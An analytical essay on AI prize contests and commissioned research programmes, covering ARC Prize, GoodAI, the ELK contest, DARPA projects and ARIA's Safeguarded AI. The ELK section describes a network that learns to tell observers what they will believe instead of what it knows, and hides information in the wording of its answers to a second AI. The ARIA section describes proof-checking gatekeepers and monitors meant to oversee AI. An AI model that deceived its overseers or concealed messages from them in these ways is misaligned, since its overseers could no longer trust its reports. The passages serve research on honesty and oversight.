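The organiser first states the problem in enough detail for a stranger to begin work, without prescribing a method, and then defines the test for success. The National Research Council's *Design and Administration of Inducement Prize Contests* (1999) divides contests into those with a set goal and those that reward the best entry by a deadline.

A prize for reaching a set goal may go unclaimed for many years. Henry Kremer's prize for human-powered flight was offered in 1959 and won in 1977. By 2022, 22 years after announcing its seven Millennium Problems, the Clay Mathematics Institute had made an award for only one of them (Santos and Korzekwa, 2022). A prize for the best entry by a deadline can have a vaguer goal, because the judges only have to compare entries, but the best entry may be poor.

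A large prize for complete success attracts attention, but most entrants know they won't win it, so organisers often add smaller prizes for partial progress. A computer can score a program, but a theoretical proposal needs human judges who can recognise a good idea.

The rules must specify who will own the result. An organiser who wants everyone to benefit can require winners to publish their methods, but an entrant who hopes to sell a method may then prefer to go without the prize.

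### Shieber's five principles

The Loebner Prize was an annual award for the program that best imitated a person in conversation. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993) that the contest had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that AI wasn't advanced enough for it. In 2016 he proposed five principles for inducement prizes in AI, which the OECD's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* summarises.

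| Principle | What it asks of the organiser | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Occasionality | Make an award only when somebody has earned it | Regular contests between rival teams encourage small improvements and discourage risky ideas |
| Flexibility | Follow the spirit of the rules, not the letter | An entrant may satisfy the wording with a trick |
| Transparency | Let the public inspect the result | Other people can then check and repeat it |
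| Absoluteness | Set a fixed standard for winning | The best entry in a weak field may be no real advance |
| Reasonableness | Choose a goal beyond current AI, but not impossibly far beyond | Nobody can make useful progress on a goal that is out of reach |

On the last principle, Shieber told Science (2015) that too ambitious a contest would be like offering a prize for space flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. He thought the full Turing test, in which a program has to pass for a person in unrestricted conversation, was too ambitious. He concluded that nobody could yet design a prize for general AI that met all five principles.

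Hugh Loebner, who paid for the prize Shieber had criticised, disagreed with him that a prize should be awarded only occasionally and against an absolute standard. In *Why a Loebner Prize*, he insisted on an award every year if there was at least one entry, because entrants needed to know that they were competing against each other and not against "someone's idea of the perfect program". He thought weak winners in the early years would encourage others to enter.

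Loebner was right that a guaranteed award makes it easier to justify the effort of entering. But Shieber's main complaint was about the goal, and a guaranteed award doesn't make the goal more useful. An organiser can partly satisfy both men by offering a large prize for reaching a fixed standard, plus small guaranteed prizes for the best entries each year.

Shieber's principles can also conflict. A judge with the flexibility to reject a trick can also reject an unwelcome winner, and entrants may suspect this even when the judge is honest. Publishing the entry and the judge's reasons should help.

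### GoodAI's General AI Challenge

GoodAI, an AGI company in Prague, launched its General AI Challenge in February 2017. Its founder, the video-game developer Marek Rosa, pledged $5m in prize money over the life of the project. The first round was about gradual learning, the ability to use existing skills to learn new ones faster.

GoodAI's *Gradual learning* explains the rules of the company's challenge. Entrants wrote an agent that exchanged characters with a simulated environment and received feedback on its performance. They could practise on a public set of tasks, but GoodAI tested the agents on a secret set adapted from it. The company offered $15,000, $10,000 and $5,000 for the agents that solved every secret task in the fewest steps. A jury could award another $10,000, $7,000 and $3,000 for the most promising ideas.

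More than 500 people registered, and GoodAI received 13 submissions, eight of which included a working agent. The best agent completed nearly 25% of the tasks. GoodAI gave no prize for performance, and its jury decided that none of the ideas deserved first place. GoodAI divided the $7,000 second prize among four finalists to reward their effort, and also gave one of them a graphics card.

Some of the difficulty had little to do with gradual learning. GoodAI added a "scrambler" to the secret tasks to encourage general solutions, which made them considerably harder. The interface used 256 characters, which caused technical problems that GoodAI later called unnecessary. Some agents used all 24 hours of their computing time on the first task. The failure of all eight is therefore weaker evidence about the state of AI than a better test would have provided.

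In 2018 GoodAI used the second round to ask for ways to stop developers from neglecting safety, or keeping the benefits of AI to themselves, in a race to build it first. It accepted essays, policies and analytical frameworks. Judges scored them from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, acceptability to the people involved, ethics and novelty. Rosa (2018) reports in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that 194 people registered and GoodAI received 59 submissions. Three entries won $3,000 each and three won $2,000 each. The judges concluded that none of the submissions was a complete and robust solution.

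The two rounds together drew 698 registrations and 72 submissions, according to GoodAI's *General AI Challenge*, and paid out $22,000 in cash, less than 0.5% of the $5m pledged. Pledged prize money can therefore be a very poor predictor of how much a contest will put into research.

GoodAI doesn't seem to have given a reason for ending the challenge, but its plans suggest that it came to see grants as a better way to develop its own design for general AI, called Badger. Rosa had intended to repeat the gradual-learning round in 2018. By early 2020 the company had the Badger design and was planning a third round to develop ideas for it. That August, GoodAI (2020) instead announced a $300,000 grant fund for open questions about Badger. The company's spokesman later told VentureBeat that "collaboration -- and not competition" was the best way forward. By then GoodAI had granted over $650,000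 to nine projects, about 30 times what it had paid in prizes.

That change makes sense for a company with a design to develop. GoodAI could help applicants write a suitable proposal, work with them during the project, and arrange to share the intellectual property. In a contest, it could only choose from the entries it received, and its staff had found it harder than expected to judge technical ideas from the limited information in each one.

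### How ARC Prize works

ARC Prize has had far more entrants and much better results. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC tasks in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. He and Mike Knoop later started the foundation that has run the contest since 2024.

Each task is a puzzle made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which an unstated rule has turned the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed space with yellow. The solver then receives a new grid and has two attempts to work out exactly what the rule would turn it into. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Every task has a different rule, and the solver needs only ideas that small children already have, such as objects and counting. Two people who tried the private tasks in the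 original set, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%.

Entrants submit a program to Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, which runs it on tasks they haven't seen. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second, harder set of tasks, gives a 12-hour limit for the whole run, an average of three minutes for each of the 240 hidden tasks. ARC Prize bases the final ranking on 120 of these tasks, which it keeps away from commercial models to prevent leaks, so entrants can't forward the puzzles to a leading company's AI.

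Winners also have to publish their code, since the foundation has said it wants to reward methods that other people can reproduce. In 2024, MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but kept its solution private and so couldn't claim a prize (*ARC Prize 2024* (2024)). The official winner scored 53.5%.

| Contest | Tasks | Teams | Money offered | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, on Kaggle | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | $20,000 | About 20% |
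| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | Over $1m | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | $1m | 24.0% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | Still open | $2m | Due on 4 December |

The figures for 2020 and 2024 come from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 2020 winner used a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations to find one that fitted the examples. In 2024 the leading teams used test-time training, in which an already trained network trains a little more on the examples in each new puzzle before answering.

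Most of the money has so far gone unclaimed. In both 2024 and 2025, an entry had to score 85% to win the grand prize, which was $600,000 the first year and $700,000 the second. The guaranteed awards in 2025 totaled $125,000, with $50,000 for scores and $75,000 for papers. The best-scoring team received $25,000.

The paper prizes let ARC Prize reward interesting ideas that don't yet get the top score. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 paper entries, up from 47 the year before. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won first place and $50,000 for a network that drafts an answer and then revises it up to 16 times. It has only 7 million parameters, the numbers set during training, while the network behind the top-scoring entry has about 4 billion. The smaller network solved 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 8% of the harder set.

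The third-placed paper described an even smaller network, with 76,000 parameters, that starts from random settings and learns from a single puzzle by looking for the shortest description of it. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. Neither network would have won a prize in a contest judged only on scores.

For 2026, ARC Prize has added a third set of tasks and relaxed the grand prize rule for the second, ARC-AGI-2. Because this is the last official contest to use ARC-AGI-2, the top scorer will win its grand prize even if no one reaches 85% (ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*). This is closer to Loebner's view than to Shieber's. It guarantees a winner, but winning will no longer show that a system reached 85%, as it would have in 2025.

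### Ideas, or a measure of other people's systems?

Companies' systems have overtaken the contest entries on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025 the best commercial result was 3.0%. The winning team in that year's contest, two NVIDIA researchers, reached 24% in November at a cost of about $0.20 per task. NVIDIA said their small model had beaten far larger ones. But before the end of the year Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task, and an outside firm, Poetiq, raised this to 54% at $31 per task with software that made the model check and refine its answers. By July 2026 the top score on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* was 92.5%.

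These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because companies take the test on a separate set of hidden tasks and don't have to finish within 12 hours on Kaggle's machines. But the gap between 24% and 92.5% is too large for the choice of tasks to explain. A company's system has passed the 85% score that once carried a $700,000 prize, though it would have had to meet the contest's rules to claim the money.

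The contest made some new ideas public, as its organisers had hoped. The 2025 winners built on the 2024 winners' published code. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger then combined the 2025 winners' network with a program that searches for short, readable rules. They reached 31.53% on the 2026 contest's leaderboard. They could do this because ARC Prize had required the 2025 winners to publish.

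It is much harder to show that these ideas produced the companies' gains. Chollet and colleagues attribute the progress of commercial systems largely to models that reason at length before answering, which the companies developed with budgets far larger than a $1m prize. They do see a similarity, in that contest entries and commercial models both improve an answer in repeated steps. But researchers can arrive at such a general idea independently, and nobody has shown that the companies got it from the contest.

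The companies' scores may also overstate how well their systems learn new things. When ARC Prize tested a version of Gemini 3, the model referred to the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data. The hidden tasks were still secret, but they resembled the public ones closely enough for training on the public ones to help.

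The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark has mostly measured systems that other people paid for, while the contest has produced a smaller body of work on cheap, open methods. Both are useful, and the contest work cost very little. Chollet and colleagues now think reaching 85% within the contest's limits is mainly an engineering problem, while matching human efficiency still needs new science. If they are right, a funder who wants ideas should put more money into paper prizes and less into the grand prize.

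### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize released a third set, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It replaces the static puzzles with simple video games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The scoring takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with people. Every leading model scored below 1% at first (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*).

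To play a game, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the screen, passes its moves to the game and determines what it can remember between moves. The importance of memory became clear in July, when OpenAI disputed GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, and the same model scored 38.3% with it (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, so which company was ahead depended on the harness used for GPT-5.6 Sol.

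Chollet replied that a harness built specifically for the benchmark was unacceptable, but companies could use general settings available to all their customers if they reported those settings and the cost. In September, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets any model carry forward notes it selects (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

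The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with another company's model, because the other model can take the test under the same conditions. The higher figure better indicates what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's tools. Neither score comes from the prize contest, where competitors build their own harness and must publish it. Tufa Labs won the contest's first mid-year prize with a small open model that writes and runs Python programs to play the games (ARC Prize).

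### A contest for theory

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, ran a contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. The center is not connected with ARC Prize.

Suppose a network guards a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. The network may contain the information that the diamond is gone, while the people watching the screen see nothing wrong. They could train the network to answer questions by rewarding answers that look right to them. But it could earn the same rewards either by answering from its own information or by giving the answer a person watching the screen would believe. These strategies give identical answers in every case people can check, so the training doesn't favour the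 honest one.

Entrants had to propose a way to train the network to be honest, and the judges looked for a conceivable case in which it would still mislead people. This is a demanding standard. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that the organisers could describe such a case for every strategy they had thought of, and that such cases might never arise in practice. But rejected entrants got a much clearer reason than MIRI's reviewers had been able to give, because they could examine the counterexample and try to repair the proposal.

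In the first batch, the judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of the proposals. In total, they received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, worth $274,000 altogether (Alignment Research Center). About 28% of the proposals won money, and the average full prize was about $7,800.

None of the entries solved the problem. The judges paid for new approaches, even ones they could refute. Several entrants, for example, proposed rewarding the network for answers that a second AI found useful, since the truth should be more useful than a person's mistaken belief. One objection is that the network could hide information in the wording of its answers, and the second AI would learn to decode it while people still read false answers.

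The judges learned which ideas capable newcomers tend to try and where those ideas fail. They also saw how dozens of people approached a hard conceptual problem, which may have been as valuable to a small organisation that wanted to hire. More theory was evidently still needed after the contest, since the Center later described a different open problem as central to its approach: how to reason formally by assuming that things are independent until shown otherwise.

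Two cases show that the rules of a theory prize need to cover eligibility and shared credit. The judges would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on the Center's board. One winner of an earlier award asked the Center to pass 25% of it to Scott Viteri, whose comment had helped him (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). The winner thought he would have been half as likely to have the idea without the comment, so he considered the two of them jointly responsible for half of its value and split that half equally. Few winners will be so scrupulous, and a prize for one person's proposal can discourage people from sharing half-formed ideas in public.

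### What an entrant can expect to earn

These numbers are invented, except the prize sizes, which resemble ARC Prize's in 2025. An engineer spends 300 hours on an entry, values the time at $60 an hour, and pays $2,000 for computing. The total cost is $20,000.

| Result | Prize | Chance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand prize | $700,000 | 0.5% | $3,500 |
| First place | $25,000 | 2% | $500 |
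| A lower place | $5,000 | 6% | $300 |
| Total | | | $4,300 |

The engineer can expect to lose $15,700. To break even, they would need about a 2.7% chance at the grand prize. If only one team can win it, at most 36 teams can have a chance that good, however many enter. The others must spend less on their entries, overestimate their chances, or have some reason to take part besides the money.

Real contests suggest that reasons other than prize money matter a lot. ARC Prize's guaranteed $125,000 in 2025 came to about $86 for each team that entered. Andrés del Campo Novales, one of the winning finalists in GoodAI's contest, worked for almost 150 hours in his evenings and weekends. If the four finalists shared the $7,000 in prize money equally, he earned less than $12 an hour. He wrote that he was thrilled to find a challenge on his favourite programming topic.

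The latent-knowledge contest paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal. If a typical proposal took 20 hours, that is $70 an hour, a reasonable wage. Prizes for theory can be fairer to entrants than prizes for systems because they can write a short proposal without buying computing time or finishing a working program. This advantage disappears if the contest asks for a complete theory.

A prize costs a funder less than grants only if entrants lose money on average. Suppose each attempt costs $20,000 and has a 2% chance of success. A grantmaker would have to fund 50 attempts, at a cost of $1m, to expect one success. A prize would also have to be $1m to attract someone who cared only about money, and more if rivals might succeed first. A contest can also reach people whom no grantmaker would have thought to approach. GoodAI's finalists included a former astronaut and a physicist who studies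 particle collisions.

### How challenges fail

An entrant may pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. The Winograd Schema Challenge was a competition meant to replace the Turing test with questions about pronouns. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. The organisers chose questions that they thought a program couldn't answer from the statistics of ordinary text.

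In the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge, no program did well enough on an easier set of pronoun questions to reach the second round. A few years later, language models trained on large amounts of text got about 90% of the main questions right, and researchers concluded that they needed a more probing test. A quickly rising score is a warning sign if the same system still fails at closely related tasks. Organisers can check for this by changing the problem slightly and seeing whether the score collapses.

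Testing entries on new questions also helps. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, offers $1m for the first open-source AI to score above 90% on a programming test, and collects each round's problems only after entries close. No model can have memorized the answers, though it may have practised on similar problems.

An organiser who scores entries during the contest can often tell before it ends that nobody will win. If the best entry halfway through is far below the threshold, the goal is probably too hard or the test has technical faults. GoodAI had no such warning in its first round because it began testing the agents only after the deadline. Another warning sign is that many people register but never submit anything. The first round received only 13 submissions from about 504 registrations (2.6%), while the essay round received 59 from 194 (30%). Writing an agent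 is harder than writing an essay, but a trial with a few friendly teams would have revealed the interface problems before hundreds of people looked at it.

The burden on entrants usually shows in who returns for later rounds. In late 2017 Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano ran a small prize for writing on AI alignment and received over 40 entries. They were so pleased that they raised the total from $5,000 to $15,000 and divided it among six people (*From Announcement*). A later round had about 30 fewer entries. One participant suspected that many people had given up after one attempt because the winners' work looked so polished, and admitted feeling the same way. Organisers who notice this can pay for partial results or offer small grants to promising entrants after a first stage. Otherwise the field may shrink to people who have savings or, like the NVIDIA team, a salary.

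Disputes about judging tend to begin when two reasonable rules would produce different winners, as with the two harnesses for GPT-5.6 Sol. An organiser can look for such cases by scoring a few practice entries under each rule before the contest opens. After its first round, GoodAI decided to use only objective tests in future programming contests. That avoids arguments about a jury's taste, but entrants can still object to the organiser's choice of test.

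## Commissioning an engineered system, and deciding when to stop

A funder that commissions a system pays while the work goes on, so it needs a way to stop paying if the project goes wrong or stops being useful. Before the work starts, the funder should settle what the contractor will build, how to test it, how to divide the project into phases, and what would end it early. In 1971 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, set unusually precise targets for a speech-recognition programme but didn't settle how it would test the results. Five years later, people in the agency and the research groups disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded.

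### Harpy and the targets of 1971

Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers recommended 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Roberts committed $3m a year for five years and intended to fund another five-year project afterwards. Five groups did most of the work, and two of them jointly built a system that never reached the final tests.

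The most successful system was Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy built at Carnegie Mellon University. The results in the table come from Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*.

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Connected speech from many speakers | Connected speech from men and women, using sound patterns fitted to each speaker |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
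| Task | One restricted task | Retrieving documents |
| Errors of meaning | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing | About 300 million instructions per second of speech | About a tenth as much |
| Deadline | Five years | First demonstrated in September 1976 |

Reddy thought the main reason for this success was that his group built several systems it expected to throw away. A speech system involved 10 to 15 major design decisions, each with three to ten reasonable options, giving millions of possible designs. The choices affected one another, so the researchers could judge them only in a complete, working system.

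Their first system, Hearsay-I, used knowledge of the task to narrow down what the speaker had said. When someone dictated chess moves, for example, it could reject words that made no sense in the current position. The next, Dragon, combined every allowed pronunciation of every allowed sentence into one network and searched all the paths through it for the best match. It was more accurate than Hearsay-I but five to ten times slower. Harpy kept the single network, but at each step it dropped every path whose score wasn't close to the best so far. A contract that committed the group to one design in 1971 would probably have ruled out Harpy, because nobody knew then which parts to combine.

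Reddy called the result one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. In *Strategic Computing*, a history of a later DARPA programme, Roland and Shiman (2002) report instead that the agency's director, George Heilmeier, drastically cut speech funding because the research had missed its benchmarks. DARPA ended the speech programme without the second five years that Roberts had planned.

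Part of the explanation is that nobody had fully specified the test at the start. The grammar alone could greatly affect the results. Hearsay-II, another of Reddy's systems, misunderstood 16% of sentences with the simple grammar that Harpy used and 26% with a more complex one, using the same vocabulary. The targets Reddy lists include a grammar suited to the task but don't specify how difficult it should be. Someone could therefore accept all of Harpy's numbers and still think the test had been too easy.

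The two sides also wanted different things. Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, asked how he would measure each proposal's success and what its "mid-term exams" would be. He also wanted research that the armed forces could use, and during his time the share of the computing office's budget for basic research fell from about 60% to about 40%. J. C. R. Licklider, who had run that office, later said that the speech project had met its main objectives but hadn't produced an impressive enough device to save it. This account seems the most plausible, because Harpy met the written targets, but a machine that understood requests for documents in a fixed grammar was still far from anything a military commander would use.

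DARPA's short-term goals seem to have helped Reddy's group, which started with almost no experience of connected speech and produced a working system in five years, though some observers blamed DARPA for imposing such goals on an immature subject. The decision to drop the subject afterwards is harder to defend. IBM continued the research, and two of Dragon's developers founded a company that began selling general-purpose dictation software for continuous speech in 1997, more than 20 years after the programme ended.

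DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984. This time its managers agreed on the tests with the researchers beforehand and ran them every year. The National Research Council credits these tests with quickly spreading the best methods among competing groups, but adds that they may have discouraged unusual approaches. Dragon had been unusual because it relied on statistics when most speech researchers were trying to give their programs knowledge of language and context.

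### Research tied to demonstrations

Strategic Computing, announced in 1983, was a plan to spend $1bn over ten years on machine intelligence. DARPA chose three military applications to direct the research: an assistant for fighter pilots, a battle-management system for the navy, and a self-driving army vehicle. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that the agency set many of its research targets, such as understanding 500 words in a noisy environment, with these applications in mind.

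The vehicle shows how such a plan can go wrong. Clinton Kelly, who organised the project, asked computer-vision researchers what they could achieve and by when, then added about 20% to their answers. After they objected, he settled on a schedule that he considered too easy and they still considered too hard. In August 1984, DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month, $10.6m contract. Most of the researchers meant to supply the vehicle's vision software didn't get contracts until 1985, and three groups waited until 1986.

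DARPA then added a demonstration in May 1985. The vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at roughly walking pace and passed. But Martin Marietta had to use mostly off-the-shelf parts, and preparing for later demonstrations left its staff little time to try the researchers' experimental programs. Some of the software it did use was very narrow. One supplier's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the supplier couldn't test it in a parking lot.

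At the demonstration in November 1987, the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour, 4 more than DARPA required. A review panel arrived the next day. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's efforts but complained that it spent much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for a demonstration. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and cancelled the project the following April. The first phase had by then cost over $13m.

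Roland and Shiman describe a better arrangement at Carnegie Mellon, where researchers fitted out a van as a mobile laboratory. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second, embarrassingly slow for a public demonstration but fast enough for an experiment. The university had offered to build two such vans for less than $1.2m. Some of the university's software later ran on Martin Marietta's vehicle, so research and demonstrations could help each other when researchers had somewhere to try things that might fail before they had to demonstrate them.

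### The plan for Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. He wanted to show that advanced AI could provide much of its economic benefit while acting only through a "gatekeeper" that first checks a mathematical proof of safety.

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI to balance supply and demand on its grid. The process would go roughly as follows:

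1. Engineers, helped by AI, write a world model. This is a mathematical description of how power stations, cables and customers behave, including what the engineers are unsure about.
2. They write a specification, which states what the AI must achieve or avoid. It might require that the AI's actions add no more than a tiny amount to the chance of a blackout, compared with doing nothing.
3. The AI proposes a way to run the grid, with a proof that it meets the specification if the world model is correct.
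4. A small, trusted program checks the proof. The gatekeeper rejects the proposal if the check fails.
5. While the system runs, a monitor compares the grid with the world model. If they stop matching, a simpler backup controller takes over.

The engineers don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. For example, a ball rolling in a bowl must eventually come to rest if friction keeps reducing its energy. Finding a quantity that falls in the same way may be extremely hard for a complicated machine, but an AI can search for a candidate and a simple program can check it. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, describes this as a promising approach for systems too complex for an ordinary proof.

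ARIA divided the original programme into three technical areas. The first, scaffolding, would provide the languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs. The second, machine learning, would develop AI that was good at using those tools. The third, applications, would try the whole process in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

The programme set aside £18m of its £59m budget, or about 31%, for machine learning, one of its three areas. ARIA planned to give all of it to one non-profit with strong governance and security, presumably because the organisation would be developing powerful AI. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

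*The DARPA Model* lists short seed funding of this kind among DARPA's management methods, along with a willingness to end projects that aren't performing. ARIA's plan allowed for the possibility that no team would be good enough, but made less allowance for nobody needing the system.

### Why ARIA cancelled the award

By November 2025, Dalrymple thought he would probably select none of the teams. The abilities of every leading model released over the previous year had surprised him. METR's measurements had also exceeded his expectations for four or five models in a row. He now expected that, even without ARIA's funding, general models would soon have many of the abilities it was about to pay for.

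Applications were about to close, and Dalrymple assumed the process had to continue. When he mentioned his doubts to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately. Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive. ARIA presents this as an example of the freedom it gives its programme directors, and the speed is impressive for a public body. But the decision seems to have depended on one timely conversation. If the original plan had included a condition for stopping, someone would have had to raise the question earlier.

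The evidence was also rather indirect, because METR's trend was for software tasks, while the award was for an AI that could build world models and prove that a proposed action met a specification. ARIA could have got more direct evidence by writing 50 small examples of that work at the start of the programme and trying each new general model on them. It could then have compared the models' progress with what it expected from an £18m project.

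Later evidence mostly supports Dalrymple's forecast. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, which would have taken a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts are closer to what ARIA needed, since many include proofs in Lean. But general models may not become good at using ARIA's tools unless their developers train them to, because a new language starts with far fewer published examples to learn from than Lean has.

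Dalrymple's answer is that ARIA will release its tools for free, and he expects AI companies to want them for training because companies are always looking for hard problems with reliable answers. A proof checker also gives a model less opportunity to cheat than an ordinary programming test does, since a faulty program may pass every test by luck or by a trick, but a proof has to cover all possible cases. The plan is reasonable, but it depends on companies finding ARIA's problems more useful than the many others they could choose.

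ARIA moved the £18m to the first area, now called tooling, which includes both theory and engineered systems. Some tooling researchers are looking for a common mathematical language for very different kinds of system. Ammann compares their most ambitious aim to the relational model of 1970, which gave databases a common foundation. Other teams are building software to store and check proofs, or studying how people can review an AI's work and who should decide which risks are acceptable.

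The revised thesis gives a second reason for the change. The original programme was meant to help build an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote that this consensus was now less likely to form in time. The programme would therefore focus on making society more resilient, starting with computer security.

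This reason weakens the original plan more than the first reason does. If general models become good at writing proofs, the gatekeeper gets cheaper. But if AI companies and governments won't require a gatekeeper, even a free one would protect only the organisations that chose to use it.

ARIA also gave up its planned second phase of applications in areas such as energy and medicine. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, as it stood in June 2026, explained that the programme had hoped to offer a safer alternative to selling general access to powerful models, but that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". "Falsifying" seems too strong, since companies and governments could still restrict future models. But ARIA couldn't base a programme due to end in 2027 on the hope that they would.

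ARIA at least limited the damage to existing grantees by letting teams in the first phase of applications finish their projects, and it considered extending a few of the best. One team had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. Those models could still be useful to companies or other researchers.

By December 2026, ARIA was using its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each system they produce. ARIA reviews applications every quarter but may make no awards in a quarter, pause the call or close it early. It had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call on the same subject, which had closed in July. The programme is due to end in late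 2027.

### When better models make a tool more valuable

The argument for ARIA's decision is partly about timing. Suppose a specialised system takes two years to build and general models are expected to match it in five, so it will be useful for three years. If that forecast falls by half, to two and a half years, the system will be useful for only six months, a loss of five-sixths, even if the project is going perfectly.

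A tool may benefit from the same progress in AI. Suppose verifying a piece of software costs £500,000 for the proof and £100,000 for writing and reviewing the specification, so a £6m budget pays for 10 pieces. If AI makes proofs 90% cheaper, each piece costs £150,000 and the same budget pays for 40.

| Value of a tool that halves one of the costs | Before AI makes proofs cheaper | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
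| Specification work | £50,000 on each of 10 pieces, or £500,000 | £50,000 on each of 40 pieces, or £2m |
| Finding proofs | £250,000 on each of 10 pieces, or £2.5m | £25,000 on each of 40 pieces, or £1m |

In this example, better AI makes the specification tool four times as valuable but reduces the value of the proof-finding tool by 60%. So the argument favours only tools for work that AI hasn't made easy. ARIA's work on helping people understand and review specifications fits this description well. Its software for checking proofs may fit too, since more proofs will need more checking. A method for finding proofs could become obsolete as quickly as the specialised AI would have.

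General models may also learn to build the tools. An AI that can rebuild a 16,000-line program might write much of ARIA's software in 2028. The case for paying people to write it now is strongest for the parts that require agreement or judgement, such as a common language that many groups will use, or a way for a regulator to understand what a proof covers.

Relying on general models has another drawback. The £18m would have supported a non-profit that had to meet ARIA's standards of governance and security, whereas the leading general models belong to companies that ARIA doesn't control. Ammann says the programme doesn't need to trust these models blindly but still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. She lists as an open question whether researchers should assume people will be able to steer the models through 2030. A proof checker can detect a false proof, but it can't detect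 whether an AI that helped write the specification left out something important.

### How far a proof can reach

The strongest published evidence for formal proofs comes from HACMS, a DARPA programme directed by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive. The software it tested included seL4, the small core of an operating system, with a mathematical proof of correctness. Ammann reports that such components held up under sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

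This shows that a proof can make a real system safer, at least when its most important software is small. But the effort of proving software correct has usually grown quickly with its size. If it grows with the square of a program's length, a program ten times as long takes a hundred times the work. Cutting the cost of proofs by 90% would then let the same budget cover a program only about three times as long, and AI would have to cut the cost by 99% for the budget to cover one ten times as long.

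Size is the easier problem because reducing the work of writing proofs helps with it, but that won't fix a mistake in the specification, which was one of Karnofsky's and Goertzel's worries about proving an AGI safe. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over writing the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to review with particular care.

A world model can also leave something out. Suppose a proof shows that an AI has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout this year if the world model is right. There is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, and a 10% chance of a blackout if it is. The overall chance is

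0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1,

or about one in 1,000. A proof ten times as strong would hardly change this figure, while halving the chance of a bad model would nearly halve it. The monitor and the backup controller should therefore reduce the risk more than a stronger proof would, provided they notice the problem in time.

A correct proof about an accurate model can still fail to describe the system that is actually running. A regulator might receive a valid proof about last month's version of the software, or about a chip that differs slightly from the one in the power station. ARIA is paying for research on how organisations can exchange proofs and be sure which system each proof describes.

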